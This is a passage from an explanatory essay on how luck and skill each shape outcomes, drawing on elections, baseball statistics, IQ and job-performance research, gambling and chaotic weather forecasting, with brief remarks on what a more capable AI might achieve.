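Voters nevertheless judge leaders partly by the economy. According to Berry and Fowler, economic growth accounts for 23 per cent of the variance in the governing party's share of the vote in American presidential elections. Since most of the variation in growth has little to do with who is in office, some presidents probably win or lose because of economic luck. The other 77 per cent includes the effects of wars, scandals and changes in party loyalty, so it is not a measure of the candidates' skill.

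Experiments can isolate the effect of campaigning. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters by post, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it did not contact. In general elections, the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. The best estimate for television and online advertising was also zero, though there was less evidence on those.

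Kalla and Broockman think campaigning has little effect on votes in general elections because most voters follow their party, and have already heard whatever else they care to know by the time a canvasser arrives. Rival campaigns were not cancelling out the effect, since an opponent would not normally know which voters were in the experiment and so could not target a reply at them. Campaigning did change votes in primaries and referendums, where party labels give no guidance. It also changed people's minds many months before a general election, but the effect wore off before they voted.

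The experiments measure what extra contact adds to a campaign already under way. A candidate who stopped campaigning altogether while the opponent carried on might still lose many votes. Campaigns can also increase turnout, which is a separate effect.

Some campaigns do better by testing their methods. Working America, the organisation that ran Kalla and Broockman's experiments, used early trials to find voters who could be persuaded. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition.

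Testing can improve advertisements too. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement moved people's stated choice by a point or two in surveys taken immediately after viewing, so the effect on actual votes would be much smaller. Some advertisements worked much better than others, but popular theories of persuasion hardly predicted which ones, and features that helped in one election did not reliably help in the next. Campaigns therefore gained more from running tests than from knowing general rules.

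None of these experiments varied the candidates or their policies. Kalla and Broockman note that some people vote for different parties on the same ballot, which suggests voters care about individual candidates. A candidate who adopts more popular positions might gain votes even if advertising those positions does not.

How often a better candidate wins depends heavily on how the district's voters are split between the parties. Suppose an unusually good candidate adds 2 percentage points to the party's share of the vote, while national swings and other unpredictable events shift that share with a standard deviation of 5 points. In an evenly divided two-party district, the good candidate raises the party's chance of winning from 50 to 66 per cent. Where the party would normally get 40 per cent of the vote, the same 2 points raise its chance only from about 2 to 5 per cent.

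## Why a small share of variance can go with a large payoff

Differences between national leaders account for less than a tenth of the variance in a country's yearly growth. But Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which after ten years would make the country about 16 per cent richer than it would have been under an average leader. The share is small because growth also varies for many other reasons, but these don't make the extra growth less valuable.

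### Abelson's paradox

The psychologist Robert Abelson found the same contrast in baseball. A colleague had argued that good teams usually win, while Abelson thought that gusts of wind, patches of mud and tiny differences in a swing decided many games. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), Abelson calculated how much of the variance in a single at bat comes from differences in skill between major-league hitters.

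Score a hit as 1 and an out as 0. If hitters average .270, single at bats have a variance of .270 × .730, or .1971. Most regular players' averages lie between the low .200s and the low .300s, so Abelson gave their true averages a standard deviation of .025. Skill's share of the variance is then

.025² / (.270 × .730) = .0032

or about a third of 1 per cent.

Abelson found this hard to believe and looked for a mistake. But he still got less than 1 per cent when he assumed a standard deviation of .042, twice what he found in players' lifetime averages. He then asked staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department, who knew explained variance from their own work, to guess the figure. The median of their 61 guesses was 25 per cent, about 75 times too high, and only one person guessed too low.

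The biostatistician James Hanley, in *At Variance* (1986), a reply he left unpublished for decades, suspected that the wording of the question had affected the answers. He also pointed out that psychologists would never try to explain differences between people from such a tiny sample of behaviour. If Abelson's colleagues were picturing a whole season, their guesses were too low. Over 550 at bats, roughly a season for a regular player, luck averages out enough for skill's share of the variance to reach 64 per cent.

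A difference in skill that explains little of the variance in a single at bat can still matter over many at bats. Abelson illustrated this by comparing a .320 hitter with a .220 hitter. Skill explains only 1.3 per cent of the variance in a single at bat between them. Hanley calculated that if each bats once, they get the same result 60 per cent of the time, and when only one gets a hit, it is the weaker hitter nearly 40 per cent of the time. But over 550 at bats, the better hitter can expect 176 hits to the other's 121, and is almost certain to finish ahead.

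Teams gain even more from good hitters, because scoring often takes several hits close together. A team of .320 hitters would get three hits in a row about three times as often as a team of .220 hitters, although each player gets a hit only 45 per cent more often. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, put the salary gap between a .200 hitter and a .300 hitter in the millions of dollars.

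### Winning 55 games in 100

Suppose one of two players wins 55 per cent of their games and the other wins 45 per cent. Each player's expected score is 0.05 away from the average of 0.5, so skill contributes a variance of 0.05², or 0.0025. A single game has a total variance of 0.25, which makes skill's share 1 per cent.

| Games | Skill's share of variance | Better player's expected lead in games | Chance that the better player wins more than half |
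|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 55% |
| 9 | 8% | 0.9 | 62% |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 100 | 99.9% |

As in poker, the better player's expected lead grows faster than the effect of luck, but here the difference in skill becomes clear after about a hundred games rather than thousands of hands. In a single game, the weaker player wins 45 per cent of the time, so it matters whether a contest involving AI would happen once or many times.

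### Correlations and success rates

In the 55 per cent example, the correlation between skill and the result of one game is 0.1, which sounds larger than 1 per cent of the variance. Funder and Ozer argue that the correlation is also the better guide to the size of an effect. They describe a game in which someone tosses a nickel and a dime, and wins 5 cents if the nickel lands heads and 10 cents if the dime does. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the total winnings is also twice as large, at 0.89 compared with 0.45. Squaring these gives 80 and 20 per cent of the variance, which makes the dime seem four times as important.

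In the basic equation, the correlation equals b × SD(skill) / SD(result), where SD is the standard deviation. When skill rises by one standard deviation, the expected result improves by that number of standard deviations. Squared correlations are still the right way to divide up variance, because for unrelated causes they add up to 100 per cent, while the correlations themselves do not.

But a correlation doesn't measure the payoff either. Funder and Ozer imagine a world in which education predicts salary almost perfectly but each extra year adds only a dollar. The correlation would be close to 1, yet paying for more education to raise your salary would still waste money. Only b, in dollars per year of education, measures the payoff.

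*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1982) converts correlations into success rates to make them easier to grasp. The display assumes that half the people receive a treatment and that half of everyone succeeds. The success rate is then 50 per cent plus half the correlation for treated people, and 50 per cent minus half the correlation for untreated people. The average effect of psychotherapy, a correlation of 0.32, accounts for "only 10%" of the variance, but in the display it raises the success rate from 34 to 66 per cent. A correlation of 0.1 gives 45 and 55 per cent, the same as the win rates of the two players above.

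The display can mislead when success or failure is rare. In one trial, aspirin had a correlation of 0.034 with avoiding a heart attack, which the display would show as heart attack rates of 51.7 per cent without aspirin and 48.3 per cent with it. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (Berggren and Flake, 2026) reports that the real risk fell from 1.71 to 0.93 per cent. The display makes the gap more than four times too wide and does not show that aspirin prevented nearly half of the heart attacks.

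The aspirin correlation is low because few people in the trial would have had a heart attack even without aspirin. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (Primbs, Pennington and colleagues, 2022) repeats a comparison with bulletproof vests, which greatly improve survival among people who get shot but have only a tiny effect on survival among the public, most of whom never get shot. The paper adds that psychologists rarely include many people who can't benefit from a treatment, so a small correlation in psychology may just mean a weak effect.

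### How small edges grow

If the stake stays the same, each game adds the same expected gain. The gain can grow much faster if winnings increase the next stake. Suppose the player who wins 55 per cent of games starts with $100 and bets a fixed fraction of the current total on each game at even odds. The table shows the median result after 1,000 games.

| Fraction staked on each game | Median result |
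|---|---|
| 1% | $259 |
| 5% | about $4,300 |
| 10% | about $15,000 |
| 20% | $87 |
| 30% | less than one cent |

With a flat bet of $1 a game, the player would finish with about $200. Staking 10 per cent of their current money each game would make them a fortune, but staking 20 per cent typically loses money, because it takes a gain of 25 per cent to make up for a loss of 20. The average result keeps rising with the stake, but only because a few extremely lucky players win enormous sums. A long run of games helps only players who can afford the losses along the way, and someone who stakes everything each time has about one chance in 400 of surviving ten games.

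Many small gains can also add up to a large one. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained (3 of 3)* describes a better screen layout for computerised tests of telephone lines, which cut the average response time by about two seconds. The layout explained little of the variance in response times, but it saved more than 550 hours for every million tests.

Parallel attempts are less useful when the same error can affect all of them. Suppose the better player's chance of winning a game averages 55 per cent but varies between series, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, because an illness or a flaw in preparation can affect every game in a series. The chance of winning more than half of a 1,000-game series drops from 99.9 to about 83 per cent, and playing more games in the series would not raise it above about 84 per cent. A company that opens 1,000 shops based on the same mistaken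 idea has the same problem.

A winner-take-all prize can give the whole reward to a competitor who is only slightly better. If the two players compete for one prize over 1,000 games, the better one wins 55 per cent of the games but gets the prize 99.9 per cent of the time. When a single race decides the prize, however, the effect of luck is magnified too. *When are small effects important?* (2010) gives the example of the American swimmer Dara Torres, who blamed missing the 50-metre freestyle gold at the Beijing Olympics on having filed her fingernails the night before. If she was right, the race was decided by something that had almost nothing to do with her usual speed.

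### When small edges stay small

Funder and Ozer think many psychological effects add up as batting skill does. They call a correlation of 0.05 very small for explaining single events but potentially important before long, and a correlation of 0.3 large. They imagine an agreeable new college student who has 20 social encounters a day. In less than a month, she will have had as many encounters as a baseball player has at bats in a season. If agreeableness correlates at 0.05 with success in each encounter, about as strongly as batting skill does with success in a single at bat, her popularity should by then reflect it. The 0.05 is hypothetical, and Funder and Ozer stress that such arguments need reliable estimates. Researchers need about 1,500 people to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero.

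They also accept that some effects fade, for instance because people get used to them. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, worry that researchers who cite this kind of argument forget the exceptions. They found 48 citations of *Small Effects*, a similar defence by Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, and 31 of them were used to justify the importance of a result. None of the citing articles discussed reasons why the result might not matter.

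Anvari and colleagues list ways effects can grow, such as voting messages on Facebook that also influenced the recipients' close friends. They also list ways effects can shrink, including people's efforts to counteract them. Opponents in a contest have good reason to do this, as fielders did when they learned where to stand for Willie Keeler. Suppose the better player adds 10 games to their expected lead in the first hundred, then half as many in each hundred as in the one before, because the opponent is learning. The total expected lead never passes 20 games, while the variation due to luck keeps growing. After 1,000 games the better player has about a 73 per cent chance of being ahead, which is lower than after the first hundred.

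Long studies can test whether an effect accumulates. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 samples covering about 21,000 young people. If violent video games gradually made players more aggressive, the link between playing and aggression should have been stronger in longer studies, but it was slightly weaker. This is weak evidence about accumulation in general, because the most careful studies found almost no link, so there may have been nothing to accumulate. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), people who run experiments in industry agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign but can differ enough in size to change a decision.

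Berggren and Flake have a more basic objection. Abelson defined a hitter's skill as his true long-run batting average, so he was predicting a number from itself. Nothing else could make long-run averages differ, so skill's share of the variance was bound to approach 100 per cent as at bats increased. With most traits, other lasting influences also affect the outcome. For example, extraversion explains about 0.4 per cent of the variance in people's holiday spending in one season, but income matters much more. If half of income's influence lasts from year to year, extraversion's share will never rise above about 6 per cent, however many holidays researchers include.

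The share of variance a trait explains can even fall over time. People who have had a good day may rate themselves as both happier and more sociable than usual, which strengthens the link between happiness and extraversion on that day but not over a year. In one of Berggren and Flake's invented examples, a trait explains 20 per cent of the variance in a single trial and 11 per cent in the long run.

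They also recalculated the baseball case assuming that 5 per cent of the variance left unexplained in a single trial came from lasting differences other than skill. Skill's share after 1,000 trials was then about 6 per cent, instead of about 75. A more skilled competitor's expected lead is no smaller and still grows with every trial, but the other differences make that competitor less likely to be ahead. After 1,000 trials, a competitor one standard deviation more skilled than a rival would be ahead about 90 per cent of the time without these differences and about 57 per cent with them. Further trials would hardly raise the second figure.

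## Intelligence test scores and success: what a narrow range of ability hides

An intelligence test, unlike a batting average, measures people outside the contest, often years before their results are known. In the fields below, test scores mostly correlate only weakly with success. One possible reason is that the people in these studies are too similar in ability for its effect to show.

### Chess players

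*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), general knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed each correlated with chess skill at between 0.22 and 0.25, so each accounted for 5 or 6 per cent of the variance in skill. The correlation was 0.35 for tests that used numbers but only 0.13 for visual and spatial tests, even though players have to picture moves on a board.

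The average correlation for full IQ tests was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. But that average covers six results, including one of −0.51 from a group of elite young players. Without that result, the average is 0.24.

Reasoning ability seems to matter less among experienced players. Its correlation with chess skill was 0.32 among players without a tournament ranking and 0.14 among ranked players, which means it explains 2 per cent of the variance in the ranked group. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that as people become experts, they gradually rely more on acquired skills and less on general ability. This comparison can't confirm that, because all the adult players were ranked and most of the young ones were not, so the difference could be due to age. The studies also measured skill differently in the two groups, using ratings for ranked players and, with one exception,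 a chess test for unranked players.

Reasoning ability also seems to make little difference among ranked players. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points, so a correlation of 0.14 means that a player one standard deviation better at reasoning is rated about 21 points higher. A 21-point advantage gives an expected score of 53 per cent.

A narrow range of intelligence does not explain these results well. In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, players averaged 120.5, far above the population average of 100, but their scores varied almost as much as the population's, with a standard deviation of 14.8 compared with 15.

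### Investors, chief executives and politicians

Finland and Sweden tested nearly all young men for military service, and researchers have linked the scores to the men's later records. Both countries graded the tests on a nine-step scale, on which every step except the first and last is half a standard deviation wide.

*IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012) matched two decades of Finnish men's intelligence test scores with their share trades. High scorers were better at picking shares and timing the market, and less prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have gained value and keeping those that have lost it.

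The gains from higher IQ were small, at least among people who owned shares. According to the CFA Institute's summary of *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2012), investors in the lowest of nine IQ groups earned at least 0.21 to 0.33 percentage points a year less than those in the highest, for portfolios of equal risk, mainly because they spread their money less well. The two groups are more than four standard deviations apart on average, so one standard deviation of IQ goes with less than 0.1 point a year. If luck moves an investor's yearly return by 15 points, that difference accounts for less than 0.01 per cent of the variance. Over 30 years, with returns of about 6 per cent a year, the highest group would still have 6 to 10 per cent more money than the lowest.

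Those figures exclude people who own no shares, and staying out of the market can cost far more than choosing shares badly. In the 2009 working paper behind that summary, the same three economists found that men with higher scores were more likely to own shares, even among the richest tenth.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom went on to run companies. The army had recorded the men's height, cognitive ability and "noncognitive ability", which psychologists judged in an interview from qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. The median chief executive of a large company (one with over about $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability, 92 per cent in noncognitive ability and 95 per cent on the three traits combined.

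That still left more than 60,000 men with a better combination, and the data contain only 148 large-company chief executives. Many of the 60,000 presumably never wanted the job. But more than 100 of them worked in company management for every large-company chief executive. Adams and colleagues mention connections and a lucky early internship as possible reasons for the difference.

Among chief executives of all kinds, cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height together explain about 7 per cent of the variance in company size. They explain about the same share of the variance in pay, after subtracting the 2.4 points due to calendar and test years from the reported 9 per cent. The difference in pay is larger than those shares suggest. An executive one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability earned about 13 per cent more than one with the same height and noncognitive ability,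 partly because he ran a larger company.

Executives' pay also kept rising with test scores among the highest scorers. Adams and colleagues split the highest of the nine score groups into four, each about 1 per cent of the population, and still found a nearly straight line between scores and the logarithm of pay. This pattern can occur alongside the plateau that Keuschnigg and colleagues found with the same Swedish test, because they averaged the scores of men at each level of pay, while Adams and colleagues compared the pay of executives with different scores.

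The evidence linking executives' cognitive ability to company results is much weaker than the evidence linking it to their pay. Among nearly 1,700 executives who had run at least two companies, those with higher cognitive ability had slightly lower operating profits. Adams and colleagues suggest that struggling companies may look for abler executives. The lower profits could also be luck, since they tested 18 relationships between traits and company outcomes and only three were statistically significant, when about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

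*Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, linked the Swedish tests to records of local politicians and members of parliament. Politicians scored higher on average than the people they represented, and the difference remained within families. So ability helps people to enter politics and win office, though this comparison does not measure how well they govern.

### What a narrow sample does to a correlation

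People selected for demanding jobs tend to be more alike in ability than the general population. On the nine-step scale, cognitive ability has a standard deviation of 1.93 among Swedish men, but only 1.21 among the chief executives of large companies. This narrower spread, which statisticians call range restriction, makes the correlation between ability and success lower among those executives than it would be if men of all abilities did the job.

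The basic equation shows how much lower. If r is the correlation between ability and results, ability accounts for a share r² of the variance and luck for the other 1 − r². Now make the spread of ability u times as large and leave everything else alone. The variance due to ability grows by u², while the variance due to luck stays put, so ability's new share is

u²r² / (u²r² + 1 − r²)

Taking the square root and tidying up gives the usual correction, which psychologists name after Robert Thorndike:

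corrected correlation = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

For the Swedish executives, u is 1.93/1.21, or about 1.6. If a researcher found a correlation of 0.20 between their test scores and performance, the corrected correlation would be 0.31, and ability's share of the variance would rise from 4 to about 10 per cent. The correction does not change b, the return to ability.

The formula makes strong assumptions. The relationship must stay linear outside the observed range, and the effect of luck must be as large there as inside it. The formula also assumes that people were selected by the test score itself. Boards don't choose executives that way, and the correction becomes less reliable the more their other reasons for choosing someone affect performance.

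The formula can also correct for a narrow range of results, if people were selected into the sample by their results. Burgoyne and colleagues suspect that this happened with ranked chess players, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 148 points instead of the 200 that they treat as normal. That makes u about 1.35, which raises the correlation with reasoning from 0.14 to only 0.19. The 200 is a doubtful benchmark, since Elo used it for the variation in a single player's performance, but using the spread of 188 among Duersch and colleagues' regular players leads to a similar correlation. Both corrected correlations are well below the 0.32 for unranked players.

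### Corrections that went too far

Employers face range restriction whenever they check how well a test predicts job performance, because they want to know about all applicants but only see the work of the people they hire. For decades, personnel psychologists have therefore corrected their correlations for this restriction. A widely cited 1998 summary gives a corrected correlation of 0.51 between cognitive ability test scores and job performance.

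Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of these figures were considerably too high. Their estimates for most of the leading selection methods are 0.10 to 0.20 lower.

The problem comes from how researchers obtained u. In most studies, an employer tests people it has already hired by some other method. Suppose a company hires half its applicants. If it picks those with the best test scores, the spread of scores among the people hired falls to 60 per cent of the applicants' spread, and u is 1.67. If it picks them by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread falls only to about 92 per cent, and u is 1.09. The highest correlation that Sackett and colleagues could find between two different selection methods was about 0.5.

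Researchers nevertheless often took a large u from the few studies that had data on applicants and applied it to the rest. In one European review, 78 per cent of the studies had tested current employees. The review still used a u of 1.61, which, together with an allowance for errors in measuring job performance, raised the correlation for ability tests from 0.29 to 0.62.

Researchers calculated some values of u from the share of applicants hired instead of measuring them, as though employers had chosen on test scores alone. At 174 American colleges, which offered places to 62 per cent of applicants on average, this method would give a u of 1.54 for the SAT, an admissions test. The actual figure was 1.2, because colleges consider much else besides the SAT.

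The 0.51 goes back to a 1983 analysis by John Hunter, who used a u of 1.5. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a u of 1.06. Replacing 1.5 with 1.06 in Thorndike's formula would by itself reduce 0.51 to about 0.39, and ability's share of the variance from 26 to 15 per cent.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*, dispute the revision's reasons for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023) objects that Sackett and colleagues assumed there was little range restriction in such studies, without checking real data for each selection method. Other critics object that the revision does not account for job complexity, which is a problem if ability matters more in complex jobs.

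The critics have a point, because making no correction amounts to guessing that u is 1. The 264 later studies are real data, but they cover a single set of tests. Still, 1.5 is a much worse guess for most workplaces. To produce it, employers would have to select people on something that correlates at least 0.9 with the test and reject a very large share of applicants. Sackett and colleagues favour correcting when the applicants' spread is known. When it isn't, they would rather publish a figure that is slightly too low than one that may be far too high.

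The right correction also depends on the group it describes. Applicants for one job vary about 10 per cent less in ability than the workforce as a whole, so a figure that is right for an employer is a little low for the population. A difference of that size won't make a weak relationship strong. In most workplaces, then, narrow samples explain only a small part of why test scores predict performance so weakly.

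### Three contests with the same share of variance

All of these corrections adjust a sample's results to match the range of ability in some wider group of people. They don't show what would happen if ability varied much more than it does among people, a case in which the explanations for intelligence's modest rewards imply different results.

In the invented contests below, ability accounts for 2.2 per cent of the variance in results, about the same share that reasoning explains among ranked chess players. Within the human range, each unit of ability adds one unit to the result, but in the third contest, ability beyond 1 unit above the average adds nothing more. The newcomer is 10 units better than the average person and plays that person once. Luck affects both results, so the standard deviation of the gap between them is √2 times that of either competitor's luck.

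| | People are nearly alike | Luck is large | Ability stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ability | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of luck | 2 | 6.67 | 2 |
| Ability's share of variance | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Standard deviation of results | 2.0 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Newcomer's expected lead | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Newcomer's chance of winning | 99.98% | 86% | 64% |

A reader could not tell from the 2.2 per cent alone whether the newcomer would almost certainly win or would lose more than a third of the time.

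The first two contests are easy to tell apart from their raw results, which are more than three times as spread out in the second. A share of variance leaves out this difference in spread. IQ scores also leave out how widely ability is spread, because test makers set one standard deviation of human ability at 15 points, however much people differ by some other standard.

Suppose the newcomer is 10 human standard deviations better than average, instead of 10 units. In the first contest that is a lead of only 3 units, and the chance of winning drops to 86 per cent, the same as in the second. As long as the line stays straight, the share of variance determines how much each human standard deviation is worth against luck, but not how many standard deviations ahead the newcomer is. The 10-unit lead was 33 standard deviations in the first contest and 10 in the second. Yudkowsky's picture of the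 village idiot and Einstein is about this difference. Someone who thinks people are bunched together on the scale expects the same improvement in ability to amount to many more human standard deviations.

The third contest is harder to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.3, only about one person in 2,300 is more than 1 unit above average, so an ordinary study would include too few such people to tell this contest from the first.

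To choose between the three, researchers would have to measure the noise, the spread and the slope separately. They can measure the noise by repeating the contest with the same people, as in golf. Measuring the spread requires a scale that doesn't depend on how people compare with one another, such as the number of problems of fixed difficulty someone can solve in an hour. They can then estimate the slope by comparing the results of people at different points on that scale. Selecting people by ability biases the correlation but not the slope, though it makes the estimate of the slope less precise. In either of the first two contests, estimating a return of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 4,400 results.

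A study can measure how success rises with ability only up to the level of its most able participant. Swedish pay records show that the relationship between test scores and pay does not flatten among the top few per cent of scores. This is evidence against a limit within the human range, at least for what companies are willing to pay. Testing whether the relationship changes above that range requires competitors who are better than any person, which exist in chess and some other games.

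## Whether luck depends on what the observer knows

In the three invented contests, luck had a fixed size that no competitor could change, but in real contests this is less clear. The objection that "luck" is only a name for what nobody measured is right about some kinds of luck but probably not all. The difference matters for any competitor that can find out more than people can.

Imagine that someone rolls two dice under separate cups. For a person who has seen neither die, the total has a variance of 5.83. For a person who has looked under one cup, the remaining variance is 2.92, and looking under both leaves none. In general, for an observer who makes the best use of what they know,

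variance of results = variance of the observer's predictions + average squared error

The total variance doesn't depend on the observer, so learning something useful moves variance from the error to the predictions. Statisticians call uncertainty "epistemic" if more knowledge would remove it and "aleatory" if no knowledge would. The boundary between them depends on what knowledge counts as feasible to obtain. Before the dice are rolled, for example, there is no result under the cups to look at, and predicting the total would take extremely precise measurements of the throw.

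The definition of luck used for golf still works because it compares replays by the same player with the same knowledge. But if a golfer learned to read gusts of wind, luck would affect their scores less, even on the same course.

### Cards, roulette wheels and hurricanes

Blackjack players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The dealer does not return used cards to the deck until the next shuffle, so a player who remembers them knows something about the cards still to come. An ace with a ten-valued card is a "blackjack". Under the traditional rules, a player wins one and a half times the stake with a blackjack but loses only the stake to a dealer's blackjack. Half of a single deck contains 2 aces and 8 ten-valued cards on average, and with that mix the chance of being dealt a blackjack is 4.9 per cent. If the remaining half-deck contains 3 aces and 10 ten-valued cards,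 the chance is 9.2 per cent.

Card counters bet more when the remaining cards favor the player. The mathematician Edward Thorp made the method famous in his 1962 book *Beat the Dealer*. A counter's result on any single hand is still mostly luck, but the average gain over many hands is not.

Each roulette spin starts afresh, so there seems to be nothing for a player to count. A European wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so players lose 2.7 per cent of their stakes on average. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, recall that the mathematician Henri Poincaré used a similar wheel to illustrate chance, because a change in the first push too small to measure could change the result from red to black. Casinos, however, accept bets after the ball is moving, so a player can time the ball to estimate where it will land without knowing how hard the croupier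 pushed it.

On a level wheel, the ball always leaves the outer rim at the same speed, the point at which it is too slow to stay up there. If it slows down at a steady rate, it will leave after

time left = (current speed − leaving speed) / rate of slowing

and timing a few laps gives both the current speed and the rate. The same timing for the wheel shows which pockets will be below the ball when it drops. The ball then bounces off metal deflectors, which scatter it too much for an exact prediction, so the player bets on a whole section of the wheel.

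Small and Tse first timed the roulette ball by hand. They predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, which would have earned a return of 18 per cent. This is weak evidence because the standard error of that return is about 21 percentage points, and random bets would do at least as well 22 per cent of the time. They then filmed 700 spins from above. The ball landed in the exact pocket they predicted more often than chance would easily explain, but the results for most other pockets looked random.

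A tilted wheel is easier to beat, because the ball tends to leave the rim on one side. Thorp, working with Claude Shannon, found that about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied tilted enough to exploit. He put the expected return on them at 15 per cent, or 44 per cent with a pocket-sized computer. In 2004, three gamblers won £1.3 million at the Ritz casino in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones. The police arrested them, but they had broken no law and kept the money. A casino can protect itself by refusing bets once the ball is moving, so that gamblers have to bet before they can measure its motion and the result is again a matter of luck for them.

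Hurricane forecasters have also reduced their uncertainty, mainly through better methods. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that used to take about a decade. The model works with much coarser data than the specialised models used to predict a storm's strength. Some of the old error therefore came from the forecasting methods rather than from the atmosphere or a lack of detailed data.

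Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares forecasts up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days, but did no better on their strength. Its forecasts also shifted more. For Hurricane Lowell, its errors were the smallest overall, but its predicted path swung back and forth while the official one moved steadily towards the right one. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center now includes DeepMind's model in some of the blends of models that its forecasters consult.

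### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If λ is the rate of growth, an error in measuring the present grows after a time t to

error = initial error × exp(λt)

A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate. Setting the error equal to that tolerance and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

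Measuring the present ten times more precisely adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon, however precise the measurements already were. The table shows the result for a system where errors double every 1.5 days.

| Tolerance divided by initial error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 days |
| 100 | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 15 days |
| 1 million | 30 days |
| 1 trillion | 60 days |

The second and third rows are roughly realistic for weather. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) says that simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about 10 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites an estimate that cutting the initial error tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics and polar regions to about 15 days.

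In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and so could be certain of the future. Heninger and Johnson reply that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present is not enough to give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Our knowledge of the present can only be approximate, because instruments have limited precision and quantum physics makes some uncertainty at the atomic scale unavoidable. They conclude that some tasks have a low ceiling on performance, even for an AI with unlimited ability to think.

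Heninger and Johnson accept that a far more capable mind could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, much as climate records give a city's usual July temperature but not the weather on a particular day. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably. They think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, but they say it is an open question how much.

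The argument establishes that there is a ceiling on how well chaotic systems can be predicted, but not how far below it people are. Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. The logarithm in the formula would produce that pattern. But DeepMind's model improved cyclone forecasts by a decade's worth of progress in one step, which suggests that they were still some way below their ceiling.

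The formula may even overstate how much extra precision extends weather forecasts, because it assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, errors in small, fast-changing features grow faster and then spread to larger ones. If the first tenfold gain in precision added 5 days and each later one added half as many as the one before, all the gains together would never add more than 10 days.

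In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small errors grow faster than large ones in conventional weather models, which they call the "real" butterfly effect, but not in AI models. They attribute the difference to training data that leave out small and fast changes. The most detailed description of a system is not always the best one to forecast from. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, an AI model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than a model trained on everything. It had learned how the fast variables usually affect the slow ones without tracking each fast variable, where errors grow quickest.

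Vonich and Hakim challenge the traditional limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to search for starting conditions that would have produced accurate forecasts for 2020. The adjusted starting conditions cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent, and a smaller set of forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days.

But the search used the weather that followed, which a forecaster would not have. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so many of the adjustments must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. If GraphCast also doesn't reproduce the atmosphere's butterfly effect, it can't show whether small errors would spoil such long forecasts of real weather.

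### Songs, posts and children's lives

Researchers cannot calculate how far ahead social outcomes are predictable, because no equations of motion describe them. They can instead repeat an event under the same conditions, or check how well the best available methods predict it. When prediction fails, the outcome may be inherently unpredictable, or the data or methods may be inadequate.

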